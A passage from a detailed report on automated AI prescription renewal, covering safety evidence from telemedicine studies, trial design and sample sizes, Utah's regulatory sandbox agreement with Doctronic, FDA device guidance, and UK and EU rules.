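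Larger studies provide rates but less detail. *Healthcare Utilization Differences Among Primary Care Patients Using Telemedicine* reports that American veterans who had only in-person visits had 3.3 hospital admissions per 1,000 within seven days, compared with 4.1 for telephone users and 4.2 for video users. The corresponding rates for emergency visits were 11.2, 14.2 and 15.1. These rates are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

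*Health Care Utilization With Telemedicine and In-Person Visits in Pediatric Primary Care* (Casey, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 782,596 children's appointments and found slightly more emergency visits after telemedicine but no significant difference in hospital admissions. *Telemedicine use in Primary Care Associated with More Timely Access* reports a similar pattern in people with dementia at one of two Californian health systems, where 5.05% visited an emergency department within 14 days of a remote appointment, compared with 4.03% after an in-person one. A 2026 British study, *Primary care consultation modality and acute mental health service use in adults*, links remote consulting to modestly more emergency mental health contacts, but not to more admissions.

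The extra emergency visits are hard to interpret. Some may reflect missed illness, but a clinician who can't examine a patient may also send her to hospital as a precaution, which is good care. According to *Effectiveness of telehealth versus in-person care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, the largest study of general medical care found more emergency visits after telehealth for acute conditions, but similar or lower rates for chronic ones. Most renewals are for chronic conditions.

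Evidence on missed diagnoses is weaker. *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model*, a 2026 study from rural Catalonia, reports that video and in-person diagnoses agreed for 78.2% of 165 children. But the study counted diagnoses as agreeing if they fell into the same one of eight broad categories, such as "respiratory", and the researchers assumed agreement wherever they had judged a video consultation feasible. *Patient safety risk associated with synchronous telehealth* (de Oliveira, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 systematic reviews covering 315 studies. All 15 reported safety risks, but many relied on small, varied or poorly controlled studies. Remote care by clinicians seems to carry at most a small extra risk, though researchers have measured it poorly.

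That record depends partly on staff who depart from the script. Payne and colleagues describe a father who played down his child's illness on the telephone. The GP switched to video and saw that the child was struggling to breathe. Another patient wanted only painkillers for his sinuses, but he sounded unwell and his story didn't quite make sense, so a trainee GP insisted on seeing him. He was having a heart attack. Software in a text chat would not have heard either man's voice. However, a receptionist distracted by a patient in the waiting room forgot to put a breathless woman on the emergency list, and the woman died that afternoon. Software should be much less likely to make that kind of mistake.

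### How harm changes when software decides

Software and clinicians can make many of the same errors, such as missing part of the history, reaching the wrong diagnosis or failing to say when to seek help. They differ mainly in how an error spreads and who finds out about it.

In one of the British cases, a pregnant woman thought she was leaking urine. The call handler followed a set of questions about urinary problems, and neither the handler nor the clinician who spoke to her next realised that her waters had broken. Another clinician might have questioned her assumption. If an automated service has the same gap, every patient who describes the problem that way will get the wrong questions.

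In an invented example, doctors handle 100,000 prescription renewals and make a serious mistake in one out of 1,000. This harms 100 patients, scattered among many doctors and many kinds of error. Software makes half as many mistakes, but all 50 fall on 500 patients who take potassium tablets bought without a prescription. The software is safer on average, but its average error rate doesn't show that those 500 people face a 10% risk. Unlike 100 unrelated mistakes by doctors, though, the software's fault can be corrected for everyone once somebody finds it, and the company can search its records for the other patients affected.

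A company can also replace the model behind its service overnight. Suppose the old version always asked about potassium and the new one sometimes doesn't. At 2,000 renewals a month, ten patients might take potassium, and the first sign of harm could take months to appear. The company would do better to test each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases, then release it to a small share of patients before the rest.

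General practices also seek out patients who don't ask for care. They invite people with long-term illnesses for tests and chase those who fail to come. One nurse told Payne and colleagues that she sometimes turned up unannounced at the homes of older patients who had no telephone, to take blood and carry out their reviews. An automated renewal begins only when the patient opens the app. The software could send reminders, but people must still take the blood and notice if the patient never replies.

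Finally, harm may first appear at a different provider from the one that made the decision. After a GP prescribed laxatives by telephone for supposed constipation, the patient went to an emergency department with a hernia blocking her bowel and died in the operating theatre. If software renews lisinopril for a patient with failing kidneys, a hospital may admit her months later without knowing that software made the decision, and the software company may never learn of the admission. Researchers can miss harm in the same way. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* reports no sign of missed diagnoses over 14 days, but its data did not include visits to emergency departments or urgent care.

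### What is known about harm from automated care

The American patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says the ranking draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own testing. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode used in electrosurgery over the shoulder blade, which could cause burns. This shows that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, but the test involved no patient.

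ECRI's ranking of health technology hazards is weak evidence about services like Doctronic's, because it doesn't count injuries and covers a different kind of product. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

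Utah's pilot and the studies at the Boston clinic and Cedars-Sinai come closer to automated care, but a clinician took part in every case. None of the three compares patients' health after automated care with that of similar patients after ordinary care, so none can show whether removing the clinician increases or reduces harm.

| Source | What it can count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and claims | Harm that someone noticed and pursued | Harm that nobody connected to the service |
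| Individual case reports | Ways in which harm can happen | How often it happens |
| Company incident reports | Events that reach the company | Patients treated elsewhere or lost to follow-up |
| Pharmacists' queries | Prescriptions that look wrong at the counter | Sound-looking prescriptions that rest on a bad history |
| Hospital and death records | Serious outcomes, whoever treated the patient | The cause, unless someone investigates |

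Better reporting would help with most of these gaps. A hospital doctor who suspects a bad renewal needs to be able to tell that it was automated and have somewhere to report it. ECRI's *AI Resources* offers a guide to reporting problems with AI-enabled devices, including how to tell whether a device uses AI, which suggests that neither step is obvious. Calculating a rate would also require a matching count of patients treated, even if the reports were complete.

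### What to compare automated care with

Advocates usually compare automated care with a long wait or no care. Doctronic's *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* cites an average national wait of 26 days to see a primary care doctor. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports the company's claim that its process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. State officials told her they hoped to lower costs and prevent lapses in treatment, particularly in rural areas.

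Critics compare the software with a competent clinician who knows the patient, and this standard leads to different measurements. The American College of Physicians wants evaluators to check whether the software misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or wrongly approves or refuses refills. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says Utah's pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis" but warns that patients who no longer see a doctor for renewals lose an opportunity for preventive care.

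Some patients would otherwise let their prescriptions lapse, while others would see a doctor, so each comparison is right for some patients. As an invented example, suppose that out of every 10,000 people, 40 come to serious harm in a year if their prescriptions lapse, 12 if software renews them, and 8 if a careful doctor does. If a share *q* of the users would otherwise have lapsed and the rest would have seen the doctor, the expected harm without the software is 40*q* + 8(1 − *q*). This exceeds 12, meaning the software reduces harm overall, when *q* is above 12.5%. If only 5% of users would have lapsed, the service causes about two extra cases of serious harm per 10,000 people. At 30%, it prevents between five and six.

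The share can also change. A service might begin with people who have no doctor, then become popular with people who have one but find the app more convenient. It could then go from preventing harm to causing it without any change in the software. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but repeat use doesn't measure what those patients would have done otherwise, which the company could ask them.

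The advocates' comparison probably overstates the problem for many users. A 26-day wait for an appointment matters less to someone who can message an existing doctor's office for a refill. A Utah pharmacist can also provide an emergency refill for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. That wouldn't solve a long-term lack of a doctor, but a patient who runs out of tablets won't necessarily have a lapse in treatment.

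The critics' comparison also has a weakness, because the number of people the software harms is informative only when compared with the number who would have been harmed without it. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. This is true, but it also applies to doctors' errors and to lapses.

### The claim of 125,000 preventable deaths

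Doctronic and the state of Utah both cite an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to medicines not taken as prescribed. Doctronic's Pavelle calls the deaths preventable, as does the American Heart Association's *Medication Adherence and CVD Fact Sheet*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, citing a 2014 review, says only that the deaths are associated with not taking medicines as prescribed.

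The number's origin is doubtful. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that helps patients take their medicines, describes trying to trace it and finding that each paper cited a different earlier one. The oldest source she could find was a federal report on causes of death, which did not mention failure to take medicine. She notes that death certificates don't allow it as a cause of death. She used the figure in her company's investor presentation anyway, because respected journals and competitors did, but has since stopped. Her search doesn't prove the number too high, and she suspects the true one is higher.

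The cost estimates often cited with it are also shaky. The Task Force for Compliance's *Noncompliance with Medications* (1994) gives a figure of up to $100 billion, but that includes lost productivity as well as health care. Pharmacy Times' *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually* reports that the upper estimate of about $300 billion covers all poorly used medicines, including badly chosen ones.

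Even with a good source, a simple comparison could credit a medicine with benefits that come from patients' habits. People who take their medicines reliably live longer on average, but they may also eat better, exercise more or drink less. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) describes a heart drug trial in which patients who took their pills regularly survived better than those who didn't, whether the pills contained the drug or a placebo.

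More medicine isn't always better. In one diabetes trial that Scialli and colleagues discuss, patients on intensive treatment to lower blood sugar died more often than those on standard treatment. An easy renewal may also be wrong for people who stopped a medicine because of side effects.

The benefit of avoiding a gap is much clearer for certain medicines. Scialli and colleagues give a first-year pregnancy rate of 0.3% for women who use oral contraceptives perfectly and 9% for those who use them inconsistently. Doctronic's list includes contraceptives, so preventing lapses could matter a great deal, although a timely renewal doesn't ensure that patients remember to take a daily pill. Utah could measure the service's more direct effect from pharmacy records by counting the days patients had no supply before and after they began using it, which would be far better evidence than the figure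 of 125,000 deaths.

### Who gains and who loses

AI telemedicine offers the most to patients with no regular doctor, who have little continuity of care to lose. A patient who has a good doctor may save an afternoon but miss a visit in which the doctor would have noticed something else. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Doctronic encourages patients to keep up their relationship with their regular doctor, which helps only if they follow the advice.

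Rural patients can avoid travelling to a clinic, but they still have to go if the software decides they need a blood test or an examination. The benefit is therefore largest for stable patients whose tests are up to date.

AI telemedicine could reduce or increase the risks that language barriers pose to patients. Payne and colleagues found that limited fluency contributed to several incidents, because remote clinicians depend heavily on what the patient says. Software that converses well in the patient's language could remove much of that disadvantage. But the clinician who takes over an escalated case may not speak that language, so the service would need an interpreter for the patients in most danger.

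Disability needs similar attention. A deaf patient may find a text chat easier than a telephone call, while a blind patient may struggle to photograph a pill bottle. People with learning disabilities or memory problems may need help with both. One woman complained to NHS England that her elderly father couldn't use his practice's online system. When he telephoned instead, staff sent him back to the website and told him to ask a relative to complete the form.

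However, age alone is a poor guide. People with dementia at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California got remote appointments more than two days sooner than in-person ones. Clinicians ran those appointments, and some patients presumably had relatives with them, so the same advantage might not carry over to software. An automated service can limit these losses by keeping a telephone line staffed by a person, provided it doesn't close the line to save money.

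### A trial that could settle the question

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because the patients who choose the service may differ from everyone else. They may be younger and healthier, or have no other access to care. Randomly assigning patients to the service would deal with this problem.

Researchers could recruit patients who want to renew an eligible medicine and randomly assign them to one of three groups. In the first, software decides whether to renew the medicine, and no clinician approves the decision beforehand. In the second, a remote doctor decides. Patients in the third do what they would normally have done, such as seeing their own doctor, going to a pharmacist or doing nothing. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of removing the clinician, and comparing the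 first with the third would measure the effect of offering the service. Researchers should report results separately for patients with and without a regular doctor, since the critics' comparison applies mainly to those who have one.

Hospital and death records would supply the main outcomes, because they cover patients who never contact the service again. Specialists who don't know which group a patient is in would decide whether an admission was related to the medicine, or to an illness that was detectable at renewal. Everyone could have a blood pressure reading and a kidney test at the end of the study to find problems that haven't yet led to an admission. The analysis must keep all patients in the groups they were assigned to, including those who stopped using the app halfway through.

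The difficulty is size. For a harm that affects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, each group needs roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The first two rows below borrow the seven-day admission rates of American veterans and treat them as shares of patients.

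| Harm with a doctor | Harm with software | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 per 1,000 | 6.6 per 1,000 | About 7,100 |
| 3.3 per 1,000 | 4.2 per 1,000 | About 72,400 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | About 235,000 |

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Showing that software causes at most one extra admission per 1,000 patients would take about 52,000 patients in each group if the true rate were 3.3 per 1,000 in both. Escalating cases to a physician increases that number. If the software escalates 28% of cases, as in Utah, only 72% of its group receives an automated decision. If the escalated patients fare the same as similar patients in the other group, the overall difference shrinks to 72% of what it would be without escalation, and the trial needs nearly twice as many people.

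Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. That might be enough to detect a doubling of admissions, but detecting a smaller increase would require patients from several states or a national health service. Following patients for longer than seven days would capture more events and suit renewals better, but it would also add many admissions unrelated to the medicine.

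A much smaller study could come first. Trained actors could ask both the software and remote doctors to renew medicines, with each request involving a hidden reason to refuse, such as new swelling of the lips or potassium tablets in the cupboard. If doctors missed 10% of these dangers and the software missed 20%, about 200 requests to each would probably be enough to detect the difference. This study wouldn't measure how many real patients come to harm, but it could keep a dangerous system out of the large trial. Researchers could also repeat it for every new version of the model, whereas a trial of 100,000 people might take so long that the company replaces the software before it ends.

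## Licensing and medical device rules

Whether a company may offer automated care depends on two bodies of law, and not necessarily on a randomised trial. Utah did not ask Doctronic for one before the pilot began. Professional law governs who may practise medicine and prescribe, including doctors who see patients by video. In the United States it is mainly state law. Device law, which is federal, governs which products a company may sell for a medical purpose, from blood pressure cuffs to software. Software that questions a patient and issues a prescription does a doctor's job but is also a product, so it may have to satisfy both.

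### Why software cannot be a telemedicine provider

Telemedicine raises a licensing problem because the doctor and the patient may be in different states. States usually treat care as taking place where the patient is, so a doctor in Nevada who treats someone in Utah by video normally needs a Utah licence or an exception. The company behind a telemedicine app generally needs no medical licence as long as a licensed doctor makes the decisions.

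Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) defines a telehealth provider as an individual with a state licence, and requires providers to meet the same standards of practice as in a traditional clinic. Software does not meet this definition because it is not an individual and cannot hold a licence. A company that let software prescribe without special permission would risk a penalty for unlicensed practice, however accurate the software was.

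### The rules Utah relaxed for Doctronic

Schedule A of Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the software to send prescription renewal authorisations to a Utah pharmacist, but does not give it a licence. It requires the software to follow the telehealth statute as though it were a provider, with some exceptions.

| Duty of a telehealth provider | How Schedule A applies it to the software |
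|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient and give credentials | Counts as met if the software follows the agreed workflow |
| Take a history, establish a diagnosis and check for reasons not to treat | Counts as met if the software follows the agreed workflow |
| Never prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or the patient's own history | Counts as met if the software follows the agreed workflow |
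| Know the medical and emergency resources near the patient | Counts as met if the software follows its escalation rules |
| Keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Not required |
| Hold an active licence in good standing | Does not apply |
| Meet the same standards of practice as a traditional clinic | Applies |
| Be available for follow-up care | Applies |
| Offer to send a report to the patient's own doctor | Applies |

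Some of these substitutions are reasonable. A patient who wants more lisinopril has already been diagnosed by a clinician, so the software has little need to repeat the diagnosis. The substitution for knowing about emergency resources is weaker. A doctor has to know where a patient in rural Utah could get urgent help, but the software meets the duty by handing over the right cases, even if it has no information about nearby hospitals.

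The exception for medical records is the hardest to justify, and the agreement gives no reason for it. Software can produce a record at almost no cost, and a patient might want one to show her own doctor. She may still have a right to her records under federal privacy law, which the agreement leaves in force.

The last row of the table is surprising, because Doctronic's co-founder has described leaving it to patients to inform their own doctors. Under the statute, if the patient has a regular doctor, the provider must discuss whether to send a report, collect the doctor's contact details, and send the report within two weeks unless the patient objects. Schedule A makes no exception to this duty. Perhaps Doctronic asks and most patients decline, but otherwise its practice seems to fall short of its agreement. Oddly, if the schedule is read literally, the software must also offer a report to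 the patient's doctor but need not make records available to the patient.

The duty to meet ordinary standards of practice also remains, which gives the Medical Licensing Board's objection some legal force. If a careful prescription renewal includes reassessing the treatment, software that only checks for reasons to refuse may not meet the standard. The state replies that many human prescribers renew without reassessing anyone, which is partly an argument about what the standard is.

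### Promises not to enforce

In Schedule A, the Division of Professional Licensing also promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the software renews prescriptions within the agreed limits. It promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

A clinician keeps this second protection only while they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A doctor who phones the patient about her old kidney test is practising ordinary telemedicine and must follow the usual rules for it. The distinction is logical, but it gives the most protection to the doctor who knows least about the case. Doctronic must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional, and the protection presumably wouldn't cover whoever answers those calls.

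In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards' wording has not changed, but the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them against a doctor in this position.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state calls it. That fairly describes the later stages in practice, but the agreement is legally much weaker than a licence. The Office can end it at any time and for any reason. Its promises bind only the Division, so another state agency could still act against the company if someone were harmed.

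The three October pilots have similar terms, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI has relief from parts of the pharmacy, nursing, medical, osteopathic and telehealth rules, and Nolla from parts of the pharmacy, medical and osteopathic rules. Expect Fitness needs such relief because its software assigns diagnosis codes from patients' answers to a questionnaire, and Utah's telehealth statute forbids diagnosis based solely on an online questionnaire. The software then drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first, but the statute would become a serious obstacle once those reviews stopped.

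### What a state agreement cannot waive

A state can suspend only its own rules. Holland & Knight list three federal constraints on the pilots: the prescription requirement, the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules on controlled substances, and the FDA's authority over medical devices. Doctronic's agreement also leaves in place privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws, and an injured patient's right to sue.

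The prescription requirement is the most awkward of these for automated care. Federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription medicine only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it. Utah addresses this by sending every renewal under a physician's name and national identifier, which makes that physician the prescriber of record.

The state has described this arrangement in two ways. Under Schedule A, the software authorises the renewal. In the FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". The second description fits federal law better. Such a protocol resembles a standing order, in which a doctor authorises nurses or pharmacists to give a vaccine to anyone who meets set criteria. But a licensed person normally applies a standing order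 and can notice when something is wrong with the patient in front of them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept software in that role, though this will matter in practice only when physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

A presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national policy of light regulation. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the order does not repeal states' authority over medical practice and prescribing. Utah's pilots are an unlikely target because they loosen rules for AI companies. State laws that restrict medical AI are at greater risk of challenge.

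### When software is a medical device

Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's current guidance on this exemption, which a regulatory consultancy transcribes in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four conditions:

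- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

The exemption makes sense because a professional can act as the safeguard. A doctor who can see why the software suggests an antibiotic may notice that it overlooked an allergy, and a state board already regulates the doctor. A patient usually can't check the advice this way, and the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Software that suggests the same antibiotic could therefore be exempt from device regulation if it advises doctors but not if it advises patients.

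A company does not always need permission before selling a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. Under those policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against many low-risk products. These can include a simple symptom checker that lists possible conditions and suggests when to see a doctor. Software that issues prescriptions is much harder to describe as low-risk.

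The FDA published its revised guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day that Utah announced Doctronic's pilot, and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the previous guidance, from 2022, had drawn criticism. That guidance expected software to offer the clinician a list of options, so a program that gave a single recommendation lost the exemption. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This is an enforcement choice that the agency could reverse.

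The FDA will also now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The guidance cites automation bias as the reason, since people in a hurry are more likely to accept what a machine suggests. None of these changes relaxes the rules for software that advises patients or acts on its own.

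The conditions suggest that a product in Utah's pilots can become more clearly subject to FDA regulation as human review decreases. In the first stage, Doctronic could argue that its software only recommends a renewal to a physician, who can read the patient's answers before deciding. That argument fails once the software sends renewals itself, because no professional reviews the basis for them beforehand. Nolla's software falls outside the exemption even if two physicians review every prescription, because it scores acne from images of the face and the exemption excludes software that analyses images for a medical purpose.

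### What the FDA has done about prescribing and chatbots

The FDA has not yet tested this reasoning in Utah. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and told Politico that the issue was outside its regulatory purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually require the company to comply. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, conceded that "maybe you could call them devices" but said the state would handle its own laws.

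Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Federal law gives their position some support, because it restrains the FDA from interfering when practitioners use legally marketed devices on their patients. But that rule protects a practitioner's judgement and assumes the device is already lawful, so it gives little support to software that acts before any practitioner has considered the case. The FDA has also regulated such software before. It authorised LumineticsCore as a device, even though the software replaces a specialist's reading of the images.

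An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any chatbots. The FDA had already consulted its digital health advisers in November 2025 about AI for mental health. Experts at that meeting wanted the agency to distinguish between products that people buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and oversees, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

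On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which composes new text or images. The paper describes a way to rank products by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper's examples range from a health risk score to fully autonomous actions such as prescribing medication. The FDA also questions whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice any less directive, and considers judging a chatbot across a whole conversation, because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction.

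The prescribing example is hard to reconcile with the statement in January that Utah's pilot was outside the FDA's purview. But the FDA has not formally changed its position. It stresses that its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

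Comments closed on 19 October. Two weeks later, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds. The official in charge has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Until the FDA issues that guidance, a company that offers automated prescribing risks the agency later treating its product as an unauthorised device.

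### The federal bill and the states

Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) in Congress in January 2025. The bill would let an AI system count as a practitioner and prescribe medicine if a state statute authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. A company would therefore have to satisfy both professional law and device law, although the bill has a reputation as a plan to let AI replace doctors.

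Doctronic might not qualify under the bill. Utah's agreement with the company is a temporary arrangement under a general statute on AI, and a court might not accept it as authority to prescribe. Doctronic has also not disclosed any FDA authorisation. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and a similar bill from 2023 did not advance. The current bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

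Several states have instead restricted AI care, mainly in mental health. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they then review. The state can fine a violator up to $10,000. A Nevada law that took effect in July 2025 prohibits companies from offering AI that does what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care.

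Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely suggest that a licensed health professional is providing or overseeing the AI's advice. A chatbot may still discuss symptoms and treatments if it makes no such suggestion. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

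For a patient who wants support at night, the Illinois and Nevada laws protect against software that claims to be a therapist, but they also prevent a company from showing that a well-supervised service could help. California's rule protects against deception but not poor advice. All three laws are easier to apply to a company that sells therapy than to a general chatbot that people use as a therapist.

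Other states are more interested in following Utah. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir. Becker's Hospital Review reported that by January Doctronic had held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and was considering a national route to avoid dealing with each state separately.

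Cicero's director for health policy attributes much of the opposition to doctors' fears about their income and jobs. Some doctors may have that motive, but that doesn't resolve the Utah board's specific concern about patients on blood thinners who develop ulcers. The companies also have a financial interest in the outcome.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain also regulates the service separately from the product. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects organisations that provide health care. The rules define treatment as something that a health professional provides or supervises, so they are a poor fit for a service without one. A company can avoid this problem by employing clinicians, and Flok Health, whose app treats back pain, is registered with the CQC. But registration doesn't allow software to prescribe, and a prescription-only medicine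 still needs the signature of a doctor or another authorised prescriber.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software itself. Great Britain's current rules, inherited from older European law, allow developers to place much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The MHRA plans to move more of it into higher classes, which require an outside assessment. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. An English patient's main legal protection against fully automated prescribing is therefore the law on who may sign a prescription, rather than device regulation.

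The European Union's device rules are stricter. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls in at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It falls in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess all such software before it is sold. National governments decide who may practise medicine, though the EU's rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

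The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs an outside assessment. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk and autonomy.

This duty does not clearly require a clinician to approve every decision. A company whose doctors review each renewal the next morning could argue that it complies, since the doctors can still cancel the supply. Reviewing only a sample would be harder to defend, because no one could override the decisions left out of the sample. The company might reply that its staff monitor the system as a whole and can shut it down.

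The EU has also postponed these duties. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, so AI in these devices may end up being regulated mainly under device law.

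### Four models for permanent rules

Utah's agreements are temporary, and the state has asked its Medical Licensing Board to help assess four possible long-term models: collaborative practice, a licence modelled on a physician's, a clinical trial framework, and oversight of the AI throughout its life. The state calls these models hypotheses and has not chosen one.

Under collaborative practice, a physician would oversee the AI. This model requires the least change to existing law, because a licensed person remains responsible, but it is also the easiest to weaken. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients each by handing routine tasks to the software. A doctor with that many patients could supervise the system's rules and statistics, but not its individual decisions. A useful law would therefore have to specify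 how many cases a collaborating physician may take on and which ones they must read.

A licence for AI would go further. In the state's outline, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would enforce the rules afterwards. TechTarget reports that Bressman has also called for a licensing framework for AI. The FDA's discussion paper similarly describes a competency assessment that resembles physicians' training and evaluation. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use (FDA, 2026).

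Someone would have to set the standard the software must meet. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA asks whether a device should match a reference clinician or the median clinician in practice, and whether to compare it with generalists or specialists. The choice could determine whether a device passes. Software that renews prescriptions might perform better than the median doctor clearing a queue of requests but worse than a careful doctor who knows the patient.

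The trial framework would make permission depend on structured, monitored trials. These would produce better evidence than the current pilots, but a trial of one version of the software might show little about how the next version would perform.

Under lifecycle oversight, regulators would follow adverse outcomes, bias and model drift (a gradual change in performance) for as long as a product is in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade is reasonable for acne creams but poor for anticoagulants, because monitoring would detect a problem only after patients had bled.

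These models complement each other. Without lifecycle oversight, a licence would cover a version of the software that the next update replaces. That oversight would in turn need trials to give it a reliable starting point. Collaborative practice could be used while the evidence accumulates.

### The comparison with nurse practitioners

Supporters of a gradual path to independence for AI can point to nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who diagnose and prescribe. Many states initially required them to work under an agreement with a physician, but more than half now let them practise independently. Doctors' organisations opposed many of these changes. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that Utah had extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others to relieve the burden on physicians, and argued that problems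 remained.

The history shows that prescribing need not be limited to doctors, and that a state can start with a short list of medicines and close supervision, much as Utah's pilots do. It gives weaker support for eventually removing that supervision.

A licensing exam tests only a sample of what a nurse practitioner knows. The state can infer the rest because she has trained for years and treated patients under supervision, and because people who can answer difficult questions can usually manage easier ones. The state can't make the same inference about software. In one of the studies above, GPT-5 diagnosed most of the invented cases while asking patients almost nothing, which a nursing school would not have allowed a student to do. A high exam score is therefore much weaker evidence that software can handle an ordinary consultation than that a nurse practitioner can.

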